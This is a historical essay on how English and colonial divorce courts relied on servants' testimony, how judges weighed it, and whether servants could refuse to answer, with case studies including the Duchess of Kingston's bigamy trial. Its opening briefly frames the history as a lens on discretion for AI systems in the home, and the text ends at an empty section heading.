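# Servant testimony in historical divorce courts and what it suggests about discretion for AI in the home

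## Why did marriage courts rely on household servants?

Servants were among the most important witnesses in English marriage litigation from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. A husband who accused his wife of adultery, or a wife who accused her husband of cruelty, had to prove it, and for most of that period neither spouse's word was enough. The proof came largely from the maids, cooks, footmen and butlers who worked in the house. They made the beds and answered the door, and a court could order them to describe what they had noticed.

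People who live in a home learn its secrets, which raises the question of when they should reveal them. The question now applies to AI too, because many homes contain *embedded AI*, meaning an AI system that is continuously present in a household and collects information about family life through microphones, cameras or memory in speakers, phones, wearables or a shared account. A court or a suspicious husband may want that information.

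*Discretion* is the practice of not passing on what one learns from living or working close to people. *Compelled disclosure* is telling because a court or other authority can lawfully require it, as when a maid answers questions on oath. *Casual disclosure* is telling without legal compulsion, such as by gossiping, answering a curious relative or volunteering a fact. The same information can be disclosed both ways, since a cook who told the neighbours in March might repeat the story to a court in June.

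### The routes out of a marriage

Before 1858, no English court could dissolve a valid marriage. The poor mostly did not use the courts, and a man who wanted to end his marriage usually just left, according to Lambeth Palace Library's *Questions of Matrimony*. Couples with money had legal remedies, and a rich husband who wanted to remarry might need three of them.

Divorce cases normally started in the church courts, which had charge of marriage. These courts could annul a union that had been defective from the beginning, for instance because the spouses were too closely related or one of them was impotent, as Capern explains in *Adultery and Impotence as Literary Spectacle in the Divorce Debates and Tracts*. For a valid marriage that had broken down, they offered only *separation from bed and board*, which let the spouses live apart but not remarry. Contemporaries called this a divorce,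 which causes confusion. Barber, in *Records of the Court of Arches in Lambeth Palace Library*, gives the grounds as adultery or cruelty and quotes the formula of the sentence, which parted the couple "until they shall be reconciled to each other". The parties had to enter a bond promising not to marry anyone else while the other lived. By Lambeth Palace Library's count, more than 800 separation cases reached the Court of Arches, the Archbishop of Canterbury's court of appeal, between 1660 and 1857.

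A husband could also bring a civil action called *criminal conversation*, in which he claimed damages from a man he accused of sleeping with his wife. Howlin's *Adultery in the Courts* traces the action to private agreements of the late seventeenth century that amounted to blackmail. The English nobility began using it in the eighteenth century, and cases peaked around the 1790s during a moral panic. Wives had no equivalent action against their husbands' mistresses.

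Only Parliament could free a husband to remarry, by passing a private Act for his marriage. The Marquis of Northampton obtained one in 1551, which Mary I overturned and Elizabeth I restored, but the continuous practice dates from Lord Roos's case in 1670. Barber cites a count of 317 such Acts before 1858. Only four wives obtained one. By the late eighteenth century, husbands regularly brought an action for criminal conversation before going to Parliament, so a husband might have to prove the same adultery to a church judge, a jury and the House of Lords, calling the same servants each time.

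The *Matrimonial Causes Act 1857* replaced this sequence with a single secular court. Its opening sections, in vLex's text, transferred the church courts' matrimonial jurisdiction to a new Court for Divorce and Matrimonial Causes and replaced separation from bed and board with "judicial separation". The new court could also dissolve marriages. A husband needed to prove only adultery, while a wife also had to prove an aggravating factor such as cruelty or desertion. The Act also abolished the action for criminal conversation in England, although a husband could still claim damages from his wife's lover within the divorce suit. In Ireland, where the Act did not apply, the old action lasted into the twentieth century.

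### Why the spouses' word would not do

A couple who both wanted to part could agree that one of them would confess. The church had a rule against this in Canon 105 of the Church of England's *Constitutions and Canons Ecclesiastical*, agreed in 1603. It required judges to sift out the truth "by the Deposition of Witnesses" and other lawful proofs, and to give no credit to the parties' "sole Confession", even under oath. The canon gives only the gravity of marriage as its reason. Two centuries later, New York's chancery court explained its concern in *Betts v. Betts*, in the text published by Counsel Stack, that spouses might collude, that one might extort a confession from the other, or that they might manufacture one to get the divorce. That court still let a confession support other evidence but would not grant a decree on a confession alone. The word "sole" suggests that the English canon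 drew the same distinction.

So somebody else had to supply the proof, preferably more than one person. The church courts had inherited their procedure from medieval canon law, which in principle required two eyewitnesses. White, writing on the medieval courts, adds that the witnesses had to be objective, which judges assessed by their relationship to the parties. Even then, two eyewitnesses could not always be found. It is harder to establish how strictly later judges applied the two-witness rule in separation suits. Because adultery seldom has eyewitnesses, litigants in practice built their cases from circumstantial evidence. The test, according to an 1871 manual of matrimonial practice that Howlin quotes, was whether the circumstances would lead a "reasonable and just man" to conclude that adultery had taken place. Such a case needs many small facts, and it gets stronger with each person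 who can add one.

Church court procedure also limited the spouses' role. They did not normally appear in the Court of Arches. Each employed a proctor, roughly a solicitor, who drew up written pleas. A spouse could file written answers to the other side's pleas, but canon 105 limited the effect of any admission in them. The courts therefore relied mainly on witnesses. An examiner questioned them in private using *interrogatories*, written questions that often came from the opposing party and aimed at their credibility, and recorded their replies as a *deposition*. Linda Colley, reviewing the historian Lawrence Stone's studies of these records in the London Review of Books, notes that officials recorded witnesses at length, servants and lords alike, "bribed or otherwise".

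Criminal conversation went before a jury in the common-law courts, where a different rule had much the same effect. Lord Cranworth, the Lord Chancellor, explained the rule's history to the House of Lords in March 1866, in a speech recorded in Hansard. Until 1843, common-law courts refused to hear any witness who had an interest in the outcome. The husband could win damages and the lover might have to pay them, so neither could testify. A servant usually had no such stake. Parliament removed the general bar in 1843 but kept it for the parties themselves. In 1851 it let parties testify in most civil suits, with an exception for any proceeding "instituted in consequence of adultery". The *Evidence Amendment Act 1853*, which covered husbands and wives as witnesses for or against each other, contained the same exception. As a result, when Parliament abolished criminal conversation in 1857, the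 husband, the wife and the alleged lover had never been able to testify in an English case of this kind.

The wife fared worst. The trial could ruin her, but she was not a party to it, and as Howlin points out, she could neither testify nor call her own witnesses. An 1854 bill to let her speak failed.

The new Divorce Court did not fix this, because the 1857 Act required it to follow the common-law rules of evidence, including the adultery exception. Section 43, reprinted in the Hongkong Government Gazette in May 1858, allowed the court to summon and examine the petitioner, the spouse who had brought the case, though it could not force an answer about the petitioner's own adultery. The section did not extend to the spouse defending the case. An Act of 1859 then let both spouses testify where a wife sued for adultery coupled with cruelty or desertion, but only about the cruelty or desertion.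 Cranworth thought the arrangement absurd. A wife accused of adultery by her husband could plead in response that he had been cruel to her, but she could not testify to it, even though he reckoned that in nine cases out of ten nobody else could prove it. The Spectator made a similar complaint that week about the "wretched half-hearsay evidence" of what a wife had told her friends.

Cranworth's opponents wanted to keep the rule against the parties testifying because they feared perjury. Lord Chelmsford argued that permission to testify would become an obligation, since a jury would assume the worst of anyone who stayed silent, and that a guilty man would think it a point of honour to lie for the woman. Another peer recalled Lord Denman's refusal to make a man choose between perjury and betraying "the partner of his guilt". Cranworth partly agreed. He could imagine a man wondering whether a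 true answer might be more dishonourable than a false one, and his bill would have let the parties choose not to testify. The Lords divided 29 to 29, which under their rules meant defeat. None of the speakers asked whether a housemaid might also be reluctant to betray a person she lived with, and she had no privilege that would have let her refuse to testify.

Section 3 of the *Evidence Further Amendment Act, 1869* (Irish Statute Book text) made the parties to adultery proceedings, and their husbands and wives, competent witnesses. Witnesses did not have to answer questions tending to show their own adultery unless they had already denied it in evidence. Howlin found that husbands and wives testified more and more often in the Irish cases after that. But other witnesses still mattered, and in one Irish action of 1873 the husband offered only his own uncorroborated testimony and lost.

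### Who the servants were

The third party the courts needed was often a servant because of how common service was and how it worked. About 60 per cent of people aged 15 to 24 in early modern England were servants, a figure Mansell (2024) repeats in *Female Servants in Early Modern England*. The book studies more than a thousand women who appear in church court testimony between 1532 and 1649. Servants worked for masters and mistresses in return for wages, bed and board. For most, service was a stage of life between childhood and marriage, and households well below the gentry employed them. Mansell warns that service varied more than this summary suggests. One servant was a widow of 40 with five children, who hired herself out by the day and went home at night, and much of the work took place in orchards and at the riverside.

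"Bed and board" meant that the typical servant ate and slept in the family's home, in a garret, in the kitchen, or in a small room close to the family's own. Servants learned about the family through their chores, and the person who made a bed could see whether two people had slept in it. Howlin's list of what witnesses described in criminal conversation trials is mostly things a servant would notice while working: stained or disordered clothes, locked drawing-room doors, late visitors, letters, a maid sent out for butter at nine in the evening. Servants didn't have to spy to notice these things, though some certainly did.

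Meldrum (1999), in *Domestic service, privacy and the eighteenth-century metropolitan household*, reports with some scepticism the view that elite London houses were redesigned for privacy in the eighteenth century and that the habit spread down the social scale. Servants still supplied evidence despite the extra walls. In an 1852 case that Barber describes, the lovers were said to have locked the library doors and blocked the keyholes, but the butler found them anyway. The social range of the litigants also mattered. Stone found that minor tradesmen and even some of the very poor could bring marital disputes to the Court of Arches in the late seventeenth century, but during the eighteenth it became much more a court for the propertied, who had the most servants to call as witnesses.

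Servants also changed households often. Many left service when they married, and before that they might leave because of a bad place or a better offer. Isott Riches, a Devon servant in a case of 1568, told a neighbour that she had not come to her mistress to be beaten or to be her drudge, and that she would not stay long. She had been offered a place with a gentleman she was in love with. Because of this turnover, many people knew a family's secrets, and some of them no longer depended on that family for their living. A litigant could therefore look for witnesses among former servants as well as current ones.

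Few of the thousands of witnesses in Mansell's church court records were female servants. Suits over slander and tithes, the church's tax on farm produce, far outnumber matrimonial suits in these records, and most of the matrimonial suits concern whether a couple had married at all. Neighbours could testify to an insult shouted in the street, but servants mattered most when the disputed events had happened indoors, as they had in nearly every suit over adultery or cruelty.

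Servants were useful witnesses, but the courts never quite resolved their conflicting duties. A servant owed her master obedience, which Mansell observes could extend to testifying for him when he asked, yet her oath required her to speak freely. The medieval rule White describes about objective witnesses would have given a strict judge grounds to distrust anyone who lived on a litigant's wages, but a judge who excluded all such witnesses would have had very little testimony left.

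## What did servants tell the courts, and when were they believed?

Judges needed servants' testimony and had to decide how far to trust it. A church court judge did this without hearing the servant speak, by reading a written deposition that several other people had helped to produce.

In a husband's suit, the examiner questioned each servant on the articles, or separate allegations, of the husband's plea, then put the wife's interrogatories to her. A clerk recorded the answers in the third person, so "I saw" became "this deponent saw". Turner (2002), in *Sex, proof and suspicion*, warns that witnesses' words in adultery suits went through as much "mediation and cultural construction" as other writing about infidelity in the period. A plain fact, such as which room a bed stood in, probably survived this process better than a servant's tone of voice or her opinion of her mistress.

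Servants also told the court only what somebody had thought to ask. Opponents had to write their interrogatories in advance, so nobody could follow up a surprising answer on the spot. English common lawyers had long disliked this procedure. Sir John Fortescue, a fifteenth-century judge, complained that almost anyone could satisfy the two-witness rule by finding two acquaintances willing to lie out of fear, love or hope of gain.

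Parliament heard witnesses in person. When Lord Ellenborough's divorce bill came before the House of Lords on 9 March 1830, a witness took the oath, Ellenborough's counsel questioned him, and the journal recorded the questions and answers. Lady Ellenborough's barrister was present. After 1858, servants also testified in open court in the new Divorce Court, and newspapers printed their testimony.

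When witnesses testified live, the other side's barrister could cross-examine them, questioning them and pressing on any weak answer. *Engines of Truth* (Schneider, 2015) describes how Victorian lawyers came to depend on this. Mid-century courts first tried punishing liars. In 1850 a teenager named Charles Allen swore that his friend's carriage had not hit a pony-chaise, apparently to save the friend's job, and a judge sentenced him to seven years' transportation. Such prosecutions then declined, and cross-examination, which critics had despised as word-twisting, became the main safeguard against perjury.

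### A nursemaid's evidence in British India

Robert Cunliffe's case against his wife Louisa began in a bungalow in Cawnpore, a military town in northern India, and ended with a divorce bill in London. The main witness was Ramonee, an *ayah* (nursemaid) from Patna, aged about thirty. Varma's *Servant Testimonies and Anglo-Indian Homes in Nineteenth-Century India* reconstructs her testimony to a court in Calcutta in August 1818, and his chapter in Sinha and Varma's *Servants' Pasts* (2019) adds details.

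Louisa Cunliffe had travelled to Calcutta to see two of her children off to England. She came back upriver with an army officer named Loftus, his wife and their baby, and the Loftuses moved into the Cunliffes' house for a few months. They needed somebody to look after the baby, and another ayah recommended Ramonee.

Mrs Loftus slept in one of the bungalow's ten rooms with the baby and Ramonee, who attended to the child at night. Loftus slept alone in the adjoining room. Ramonee testified that twice, late at night, Louisa passed quietly through their room into his, where he lifted the mosquito net over his bed and invited her to sit down. They talked in a language Ramonee did not understand. Both times Ramonee then fell asleep, so she could not tell the court when Louisa had gone back to her own room.

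Ramonee saw Louisa, a married woman, go to another man's bed at night and stay for an unknown length of time, and the court had to infer adultery from that. Ramonee could not follow their conversation, so she could not say whether it was innocent. She also slept for some hours, and the court interpreted those hours against Louisa. But Ramonee's admission that she fell asleep is a reason to believe her, since a witness inventing the story could easily have claimed to see how the visit ended. Varma calls her evidence crucial in establishing the affair.

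Cunliffe obtained damages from Loftus and a separation from his wife. He then sought a full divorce from Parliament, but his servants could not easily travel to London to testify. An Act of 1820 let courts in India examine witnesses and send the record to the House of Lords. A bibliography of printed case reports from British India lists thirteen sets of the resulting papers, printed between 1829 and 1862. The longest is 121 pages.

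By the time the Calcutta court took evidence for Cunliffe's bill, Ramonee had disappeared. Varma's essay dates the hearing to 1823, but the testimony he cites in Sinha and Varma is from July 1822. The court questioned four male servants who had worked for Cunliffe for between eight and twelve years. Three of them knew nothing useful about the affair, and the court mainly asked whether they had known Ramonee. The fourth, Cocundoo, was a torchbearer. On the journey from Calcutta, Louisa had dined on the Loftuses' boat and slept on hers, and his job was to light her way back after dinner. He described encounters he had seen between her and Loftus along the way.

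The male servants also explained how they had searched for Ramonee, and their account contains facts that a hostile barrister could have used. Ramonee had already left the household in 1818, but Cunliffe seems to have arranged and paid for her boat to Calcutta, with one of his men as escort. She stayed there with a Mr Hunter, a friend of Cunliffe's, and had started work as Hunter's ayah a few days before she testified. This need not have been a bribe, since somebody had to pay for a journey of several hundred miles and she needed work, but it meant that the most important witness against Louisa depended for her wages on a friend of Louisa's husband.

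The searchers traced Ramonee to a house in Patna that she called home. She had gone back there from Calcutta, fallen ill during a cholera epidemic and left with another woman. One searcher believed she was dead. The printed evidence on the bill therefore used her 1818 deposition instead of new testimony from her. Cunliffe won his case, although nobody could question her further about those two nights.

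Varma has collected about thirty such trials, held in Calcutta, Bombay, Madras and Ceylon between the early 1820s and the early 1860s. What servants knew depended much more on their job than on how long they had served. An ayah worked in the bedroom, while a man who had waited at table for ten years might know almost nothing of what went on there. Yet ayahs rarely stayed long. Families often hired them around a birth and discharged them within months, or no longer needed them once the children left for school in England. The servants who had seen the most therefore often had the weakest ties to the family and were the hardest to find again.

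In these trials the servants usually backed the husband, and the wives rarely appeared or called their own witnesses. Closeness to the mistress did not make an ayah speak well of her, which Varma attributes partly to the distance of class, race and language between them. That may be right, but the sample is also skewed toward testimony against wives, because husbands brought these suits and had little reason to call an ayah who would have defended the wife.

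### Beds, doors and sightlines

English servants also described circumstances more often than adultery itself. In 1864 Vice-Admiral Henry Codrington sought a divorce from his wife Helen over her conduct in Malta, where he had been dockyard superintendent. He named a Colonel Anderson as her lover, but several of the servants' stories were about a young army lieutenant, Herbert Mildmay. Friends of Lydiard Park's *The Codrington Divorce* reprints some of this testimony from The Times.

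George Duff, a former footman, testified that Mrs Codrington used to sit with Mildmay in the dark in a room called the office, sometimes for an hour. Once, after midnight, he came across them in the passage outside with Mildmay's arm round her neck. He said he had also gone home with them from operas and balls in the admiral's gondola, standing with his back to the cabin door because there was no room for him inside. The cabin was dark and he could not see in, but the door shook, and the boat hung so far to one side that the boatman struggled to row and Duff had to move across to balance it. He also described noises on a landing, where he picked up pieces of her headdress and bodice the next morning.

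The cook, Sarah Nichols, went with the party to a hotel in Courmayeur, in the Alps. She said that she carried letters from Mrs Codrington to Mildmay's bedroom four or five times before she objected, and that her mistress was always very particular about locking the doors between the rooms. But Nichols slept in Mrs Codrington's bedroom, and Mildmay's was in another part of the hotel. Her evidence therefore points to an indiscreet correspondence and, if anything, makes adultery at the hotel less likely.

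Codrington got his divorce partly on the servants' evidence, but a friend of the couple gave more damaging evidence about what Helen had confessed to her. The Sydney Morning Herald wrote that the evidence as a whole suggested a guilty woman, but that "taken separately, the proofs are legally weak". Weak proofs can add up to a strong case only if they are independent. The accounts of the dark office, the tilting gondola and the torn bodice all came from Duff, so a court that doubted him would have had to doubt all three. As the accused wife, Helen could not testify in reply.

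In the Campbell divorce case of 1886, Gertrude, Lady Colin Campbell, who already had a legal separation from her husband for cruelty, accused him of adultery as well. He sued her in return, accusing her of adultery with four men, including the Duke of Marlborough and the captain of London's fire brigade. James O'Neill, the couple's former butler, swore that he had watched her with a man through a keyhole at 79 Cadogan Place. According to Jezebel's *Lady Colin*, the whole jury went to the house and looked through the keyhole.

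This was sensible, because it could rule out O'Neill's story if a person at the keyhole couldn't have seen what he described. But it could not show that he had been there, or that the light and furniture had been the same some three years earlier, when Lady Colin still lived in the house.

The court also heard from a housemaid named Watson, whom Lady Colin's side had accused of sleeping with Lord Colin, which gave her a reason to resent Lady Colin. Watson denied the accusation, and medical evidence supported her. She testified very firmly against Lady Colin, but Te Aroha News' *Conflicting Evidence* reported that a severe cross-examination considerably damaged the value of her testimony. A good barrister could do that to a truthful but frightened young woman as well as to a liar.

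Servants helped the accused men too, and the Feilding Star's brief report, *Divorce in High Life*, attributes the strength of their cases chiefly to servants' testimony. After eighteen days the jurors could not agree, and The Spectator reported a hint that they had split six against six. The judge implored them to try again, and they then found that neither spouse had committed adultery, so both petitions failed. The New Zealand Herald's *The Campbell Divorce Case* put the cost at probably more than £15,000. The Spectator observed that either this verdict or the opposite one would imply that a great many witnesses had committed perjury. The verdict does not show whether the jurors thought the butler was lying or thought the keyhole gave too poor a view.

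### Why a court might distrust a servant

Poverty counted against a witness. Until the late seventeenth century, church courts routinely asked witnesses what their goods were worth after debts, on the theory that people with property were harder to bribe. Lawyers argued that poor witnesses would swear to anything for a drink, and that employers could put pressure on witnesses who depended on them. Most servants were open to both attacks. Some poor witnesses tried to preempt the first by telling the court that they were poor but honest.

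The other side could challenge a maid's testimony whether or not she still worked in the house. If she did, she needed her wages and later a good reference, so they could argue that she was afraid of whoever paid her, usually the husband. A maid who had left was freer to speak, but if her mistress had dismissed her, they could argue that she wanted revenge. A lawyer could nearly always find a motive for a servant to lie, so the existence of one mattered less than whether it had changed her testimony.

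Courts also judged servants by what sort of people they were. Schneider argues that Victorian judges came to treat many lies as regrettable but expected when the liar was female, lower-class or not English. The British in India regarded honesty as part of their own national character. One punishment for perjury there was to tattoo "I am a perjurer" on the offender's forehead, though few judges were willing to order it.

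Even so, courts in India repeatedly relied on Indian servants. Varma suggests that this somewhat undermined the usual view of Indians as untrustworthy. A less generous explanation is that the servants in these trials were mostly supporting a British officer's account of his wife. The trials don't show how the same judges would have treated testimony from an ayah who contradicted him.

### How courts looked for corroboration

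In *Hawkins v. Hawkins* (1886), the Maryland Court of Appeals explained why courts needed testimony even from biased servants. Mrs Hawkins wanted a separation from bed and board because of her husband's cruelty, and much of the testimony came from household servants, some of them obviously partisan. The judges declined to throw it out. Following an English case, they reasoned that violence between spouses usually happens in secret and that servants, especially the wife's own, are the only people likely to witness it.

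They then explained how to weigh such testimony. A judge should allow for any bias the servant shows. If she seems reasonably fair, he should check what he can of her story against other evidence, and if those parts hold up, he may believe the parts he can't check.

In *Hawkins*, much of the testimony could be confirmed. Witnesses described the husband whipping his wife with a buggy whip, hard enough to leave marks, and dragging her by the hair from one room to another. His own witnesses strongly supported these accounts, and he had admitted to violence himself. The Maryland Court of Appeals held that the wife had proved cruelty. The husband had accused her of attacking him with a knife and a pistol, but the evidence did not support his charges.

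This method is weakest at its last step, because a servant may be right about everything a court can check and still be lying about the one thing it can't, as a careful liar would. The New Jersey appeal judge Vredenburgh observed in *Brown v. Brown* (1901) that even corrupt witnesses usually start from facts and lie by distorting them.

Mr Brown, of Jersey City, accused his wife of adultery with Will Cane, the younger brother of her friend Mrs Van Keuren, and a lower court granted him a divorce. On appeal, the case depended on two evenings in the autumn of 1898, each with a single witness. Maria Mitchell, a servant, testified about an evening at the Browns' house, and Coyne, a detective Brown was paying, testified about one at the Van Keurens'. New Jersey law allowed one witness to prove adultery even if the wife denied it on oath, but the weight of that testimony depended on the witness's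 character and on whether the story was probable and consistent.

Mitchell said she had come up from the kitchen with a message about breakfast, looked into the back room and seen Mrs Brown and Cane in a compromising position on a lounge. She first said she had opened the door unexpectedly, but under cross-examination she said it was already partly open. She was not sure whether this was in September or October, and she could not say which wall the lounge stood against. By her own account, there were lights on, the double doors between the rooms were open, and Cane's sister and a well-known local lawyer were in the parlour. Four people, including Mrs Brown and Cane, contradicted her under oath.

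Vredenburgh accepted that Cane and Mrs Brown had probably been in the back room together. He did not believe the rest, because the two servants might come past at any moment and the husband might come home. The light and open doors suggested innocence here, whereas darkness and locked doors had helped to suggest guilt in the Codrington case. The inference is reasonable, but people sometimes take foolish risks.

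His treatment of Mitchell's character is less convincing. He gave weight to the fact that she could not write her name, and that she said she didn't know when counsel asked how old she was, where she came from and whether she was married. Vredenburgh suspected that she was hiding something, probably that the detective had found her the job. The lower court judge had thought her merely "somewhat stupid". Neither impression helps much in deciding what she saw through the door.

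The dates the servants joined the household are better evidence. Rose Leary started on 9 September 1898 and Mitchell on the same day or the next. Rose Sexton followed on 14 October, apparently with the detective's involvement, and Maggie Meehan on 1 November. Brown began his suit in mid-November, and all four became important witnesses for him. In August, before any of them arrived, he had already spoken of getting a divorce. Vredenburgh concluded that Brown, or the detective acting for him, had been filling the house with witnesses.

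Brown had mentioned his plan to another servant, Lizzie McCabe. On 29 August he met her in New York. She told others that he took her to the theatre and to dinner with wine, and kissed her. She spent the night at his apartments. Mrs Brown dismissed her a few days later. McCabe told people that she would "get even", and later that she had "fixed Mrs. Brown". The lower court had inferred that Brown was kind to McCabe so that she would tell him what she knew. Vredenburgh replied that such treatment was more likely to make her "tell what she did not know".

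Part of McCabe's testimony could be checked. She swore that Mrs Brown had been in a hammock with Cane one Sunday and had jumped out when she heard that her husband had arrived. Five other people who were there gave a different account, and Brown, who had good reason to remember it, did not confirm the story. Vredenburgh thought that hostility had affected what the servants noticed as well as what they said. They even treated the cup of hot water that Mrs Brown took upstairs at night as suspicious, though it was a common remedy for indigestion.

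The detective's evidence was no better. Coyne had stood on a rocking chair outside the Van Keurens' house on a stormy night, watching shadows on a window blind. He claimed that one of them was Mrs Brown, partly undressed, and that he knew her by her voice, although he had never spoken to her. He later admitted that he couldn't say how she had been dressed before Mr Van Keuren came home, and Van Keuren swore that he had found her fully dressed.

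Brown had many witnesses who seemed to support one another, but he was paying the detective and the servants in his house, and he had courted McCabe. Their agreement added little because his influence could explain all of it. In *Hawkins*, by contrast, the confirmation had come from the husband's side, which had no reason to help the wife. All fifteen judges in *Brown* voted to reverse the divorce and dismiss the petition.

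## Could a servant refuse to testify about the family?

Some of Mr Brown's servants seem to have been happy to testify. Other servants would have preferred to stay out of it, but under English law, a servant who knew something relevant had to answer if a court called her, even if she had promised her mistress never to tell. The 1869 Act protected witnesses from questions about their own adultery, but not from questions about the family.

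### How courts made witnesses come

Church courts summoned people by *citation*. Until 1813 the penalty for ignoring one was excommunication, or exclusion from the church. This could lead to prison, so even somebody who rarely attended church might have feared it. The judge reported the excommunication to the Court of Chancery, which sent the sheriff a writ for the person's arrest. Under the medieval rules that White describes, an excommunicated person could not testify, so the penalty could disqualify the witness the court had summoned.

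UK Parliament's *Ecclesiastical Courts Act 1813* removed the religious step. If somebody ignored a citation or disobeyed an order, the judge now declared that person "contumacious and in contempt" and told Chancery within ten days. The sheriff then held the offender, with no maximum term, until he or she obeyed and paid the costs of the contempt. The Act did not single out witnesses, but it covered "any Person or Persons" whom a court had properly cited, which could include a housemaid. The costs alone could have been a serious threat to someone on a maid's wages.

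These powers worked better against servants than against some of their employers. In September 1831 a speaker in the House of Lords, reported in Hansard, complained that about 1,000 members of the two Houses were beyond the reach of the church courts, even in divorce suits. According to the preamble to an 1832 bill, UK Parliament's *An Act for enforcing the Process upon Contempts in the Courts Ecclesiastical*, a church court's orders also had no force outside its district. A court could therefore imprison a peer's cook for disobedience but not the peer, though the cook might also escape by taking a job in another district.

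The common-law courts used the *subpoena*, a writ ordering someone to attend and give evidence under threat of a penalty. The House of Lords could also summon witnesses when it sat as a court. None of these courts could physically force a witness to speak. Lord Camden told the Lords in 1776 that there was "no power of torture in this kingdom" to extract evidence, and a witness could choose to stay silent and take the punishment.

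### The Duchess of Kingston's secret

Camden was speaking at the trial of the Duchess of Kingston. Melville's *Trial of The Duchess of Kingston* (1927) reprints the proceedings, in which a maid, a surgeon and a viscount all had to answer questions about the same secret.

In 1744 the future duchess was Elizabeth Chudleigh, a maid of honour in the Princess of Wales's household. The post paid £400 a year, and she would lose it if she married. That August, at eleven at night, she married a young naval lieutenant named Augustus Hervey in a small church at the end of her cousin's garden in Hampshire. Ann Cradock, her aunt's maid, watched the ceremony and went ahead to check that none of the other servants would see the party come back. The couple kept the marriage secret, and later the birth of a son, who died in infancy. Then they quarrelled and separated.

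In 1768 Hervey wanted a divorce. Chudleigh instead brought a church court suit for *jactitation of marriage*, which asks a court to stop somebody from falsely claiming to be your spouse. According to the Attorney-General, Hervey deliberately defended it badly. His pleadings put the wedding in the wrong building and named a clergyman and two witnesses, all dead. Hervey had told Cradock that he would have to call her as a witness, but he instead called her husband, who had only heard a rumour. The court found that there had been no marriage, and Chudleigh married the Duke of Kingston.

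A court's power to compel a witness does little when neither side wants her evidence. Cradock had seen the wedding and was still alive, but she could not affect the result because nobody asked her to testify.

After the duke's death the duchess stood trial for bigamy before the House of Lords, and this time the prosecution called Cradock as its first witness. Cradock had already received a subpoena to appear before the grand jury at Hicks Hall. She described the wedding and said she had seen the couple in bed together. On Hervey's last morning she had gone in at five to wake him and found them both asleep. She thought it was August because the greengages, which the couple were very fond of, were ripe. She had never seen the baby. Chudleigh had promised to take her in the princess's coach, but then came to her in great grief and told her it was dead.

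The Duke of Richmond asked what she would have said if someone had asked about the marriage while it was still a secret. She replied that several people had asked, that she had always told them no, and that she had talked about it only after the secret was out. So she had lied for the family, probably for years, and none of the peers reproached her for it. But nobody, including her, claimed that her promise entitled her to keep silent now.

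The defence and several peers were more interested in who had offered Cradock money. Three or four years earlier, the duchess had offered her twenty guineas a year to go and live in Yorkshire, Derbyshire or Northumberland. Cradock was miserable at being "banished", as she put it, but agreed to go to Yorkshire. She got as far as the duchess's house at Thoresby before illness and unhappiness made her give up, and she never received the annuity. More recently, a livery-stable keeper named Fozard had written that a gentleman would find her a paid post with little or no work. Cradock denied that either offer depended on her evidence. She admitted that somebody she couldn't identify had once told her she might get as much as the duchess had offered if she "would speak the truth".

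She also said she never knew why the duchess wanted her to move. If the aim was to keep her from testifying, the safest course was to put her somewhere a prosecutor was unlikely to look, because the duchess could not give her a right to refuse.

### The surgeon and the viscount

Caesar Hawkins, a surgeon, had been in the room when the baby was born so that he could prove the birth later if necessary. Counsel asked him whether the couple had ever told him they were married. Hawkins replied that he was not sure how much of a "confidential trust" his professional honour allowed him to disclose.

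Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, proposed answering that a surgeon who revealed such secrets voluntarily would be guilty of "a breach of honour and of great indiscretion". But he said the law required a surgeon to reveal them in court, in both civil and criminal cases, and that nobody would ever call this an indiscretion. No peer disagreed, so Hawkins testified.

He said that both of them had spoken to him of being married. He also recalled the duchess calling the ceremony a "scrambling, shabby business", so incomplete that she would have been as unwilling to swear she was married as to swear she wasn't. He could not say when the child was born. If he had made a note, he might have destroyed it, because he usually got rid of papers that it might be improper for others to find after his death. He was under no order to preserve them.

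The next witness, Sophia Fettiplace, also asked to be excused, but the Lord High Steward, who was presiding, told her to answer. She remembered the duchess telling her, probably only once, that she had married Hervey in a summer-house in a garden. The wedding had been in a church, so forcing Fettiplace to repeat a conversation from decades earlier didn't ensure that she remembered it correctly.

Viscount Barrington had known the duchess for more than thirty years, and he resisted more strongly. He said that, as a man of honour, he could not reveal what a friend had told him in confidence unless his oath to tell the whole truth made silence perjury. The duchess then released him from every obligation of honour, but Barrington wondered whether her generosity ought to bind him even more tightly. He had a point, because she was on trial in front of the people who wanted the answer and could hardly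 have told him to keep quiet.

The peers disagreed. Richmond thought Barrington should have to disclose facts but not private conversations. Lord Lyttelton sympathised, and added that evidence of conversations was too loose to be worth much. Camden thought debating the etiquette of honour was beneath a court that tried "lives and liberties". The prosecution offered to do without Barrington's evidence. The Lords adjourned, then ruled that Barrington was "bound by law to answer all such questions as shall be put".

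Neither side's counsel asked Barrington anything, but Lord Radnor did. Barrington first checked with the Attorney-General that his oath required an answer. He said that about thirty years earlier the duchess had told him of "an engagement of a matrimonial kind" with Hervey, but that he was not enough of a lawyer to say whether it amounted to a marriage.

The maid, the surgeon and the viscount all had to testify, but the House treated them differently. It debated Barrington's honour at length and adjourned to consider it, though his answer proved very little. Cradock's evidence was much more useful, but the House mostly wanted to know who had been paying her. Richmond's compromise would not have helped her either. It would have protected conversations, but Cradock was dangerous because she had seen the wedding and the couple in bed.

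The Lords convicted the duchess. She then claimed the benefit of peerage, which would spare her the usual punishment, and they allowed it.

### Keeping quiet and refusing to answer

Hawkins had treated his duty not to volunteer a secret as though it might also be a right not to answer questions about it. Mansfield separated the two. The surgeon owed the people who had trusted him a duty not to disclose their secret casually, such as by telling the story at dinner, but he had no right to refuse to answer the court.

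There is a good reason to give servants a duty of secrecy without a right to refuse to testify. If a promise of secrecy excused people from testifying, those with the most to hide would have the most reason to demand such promises. Someone planning a bigamous marriage could swear the witnesses to the first marriage to secrecy, and a violent husband could do the same to his household.

The rule also gave the witness some protection. Mansfield told the peers that their ruling would be "a clear justification to all the world" for Hawkins. A maid under subpoena could likewise tell her mistress that she had no choice, although a mistress who lost her case might not forgive her. This excuse was strongest if the maid answered only what counsel asked. If she added scandal nobody had asked about, she was volunteering again, although her oath to tell the whole truth made it hard to say where answering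 ended and volunteering began.

A litigant has to find out that a servant knows something before he can call her to testify, and he usually finds out because somebody has talked. Cradock had told many people about the wedding by the time of the trial. The law could excuse her for answering in court, but it didn't excuse whoever first revealed the secret.

In 1792 Thomas Whitehead, once the duke's valet, published a book of anecdotes about the couple. He did not have the excuse that a court had asked for them, and explained instead that he was ill and poor and needed the money. Melville calls the book "vulgar, spiteful, and inaccurate".

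### Why lawyers were different

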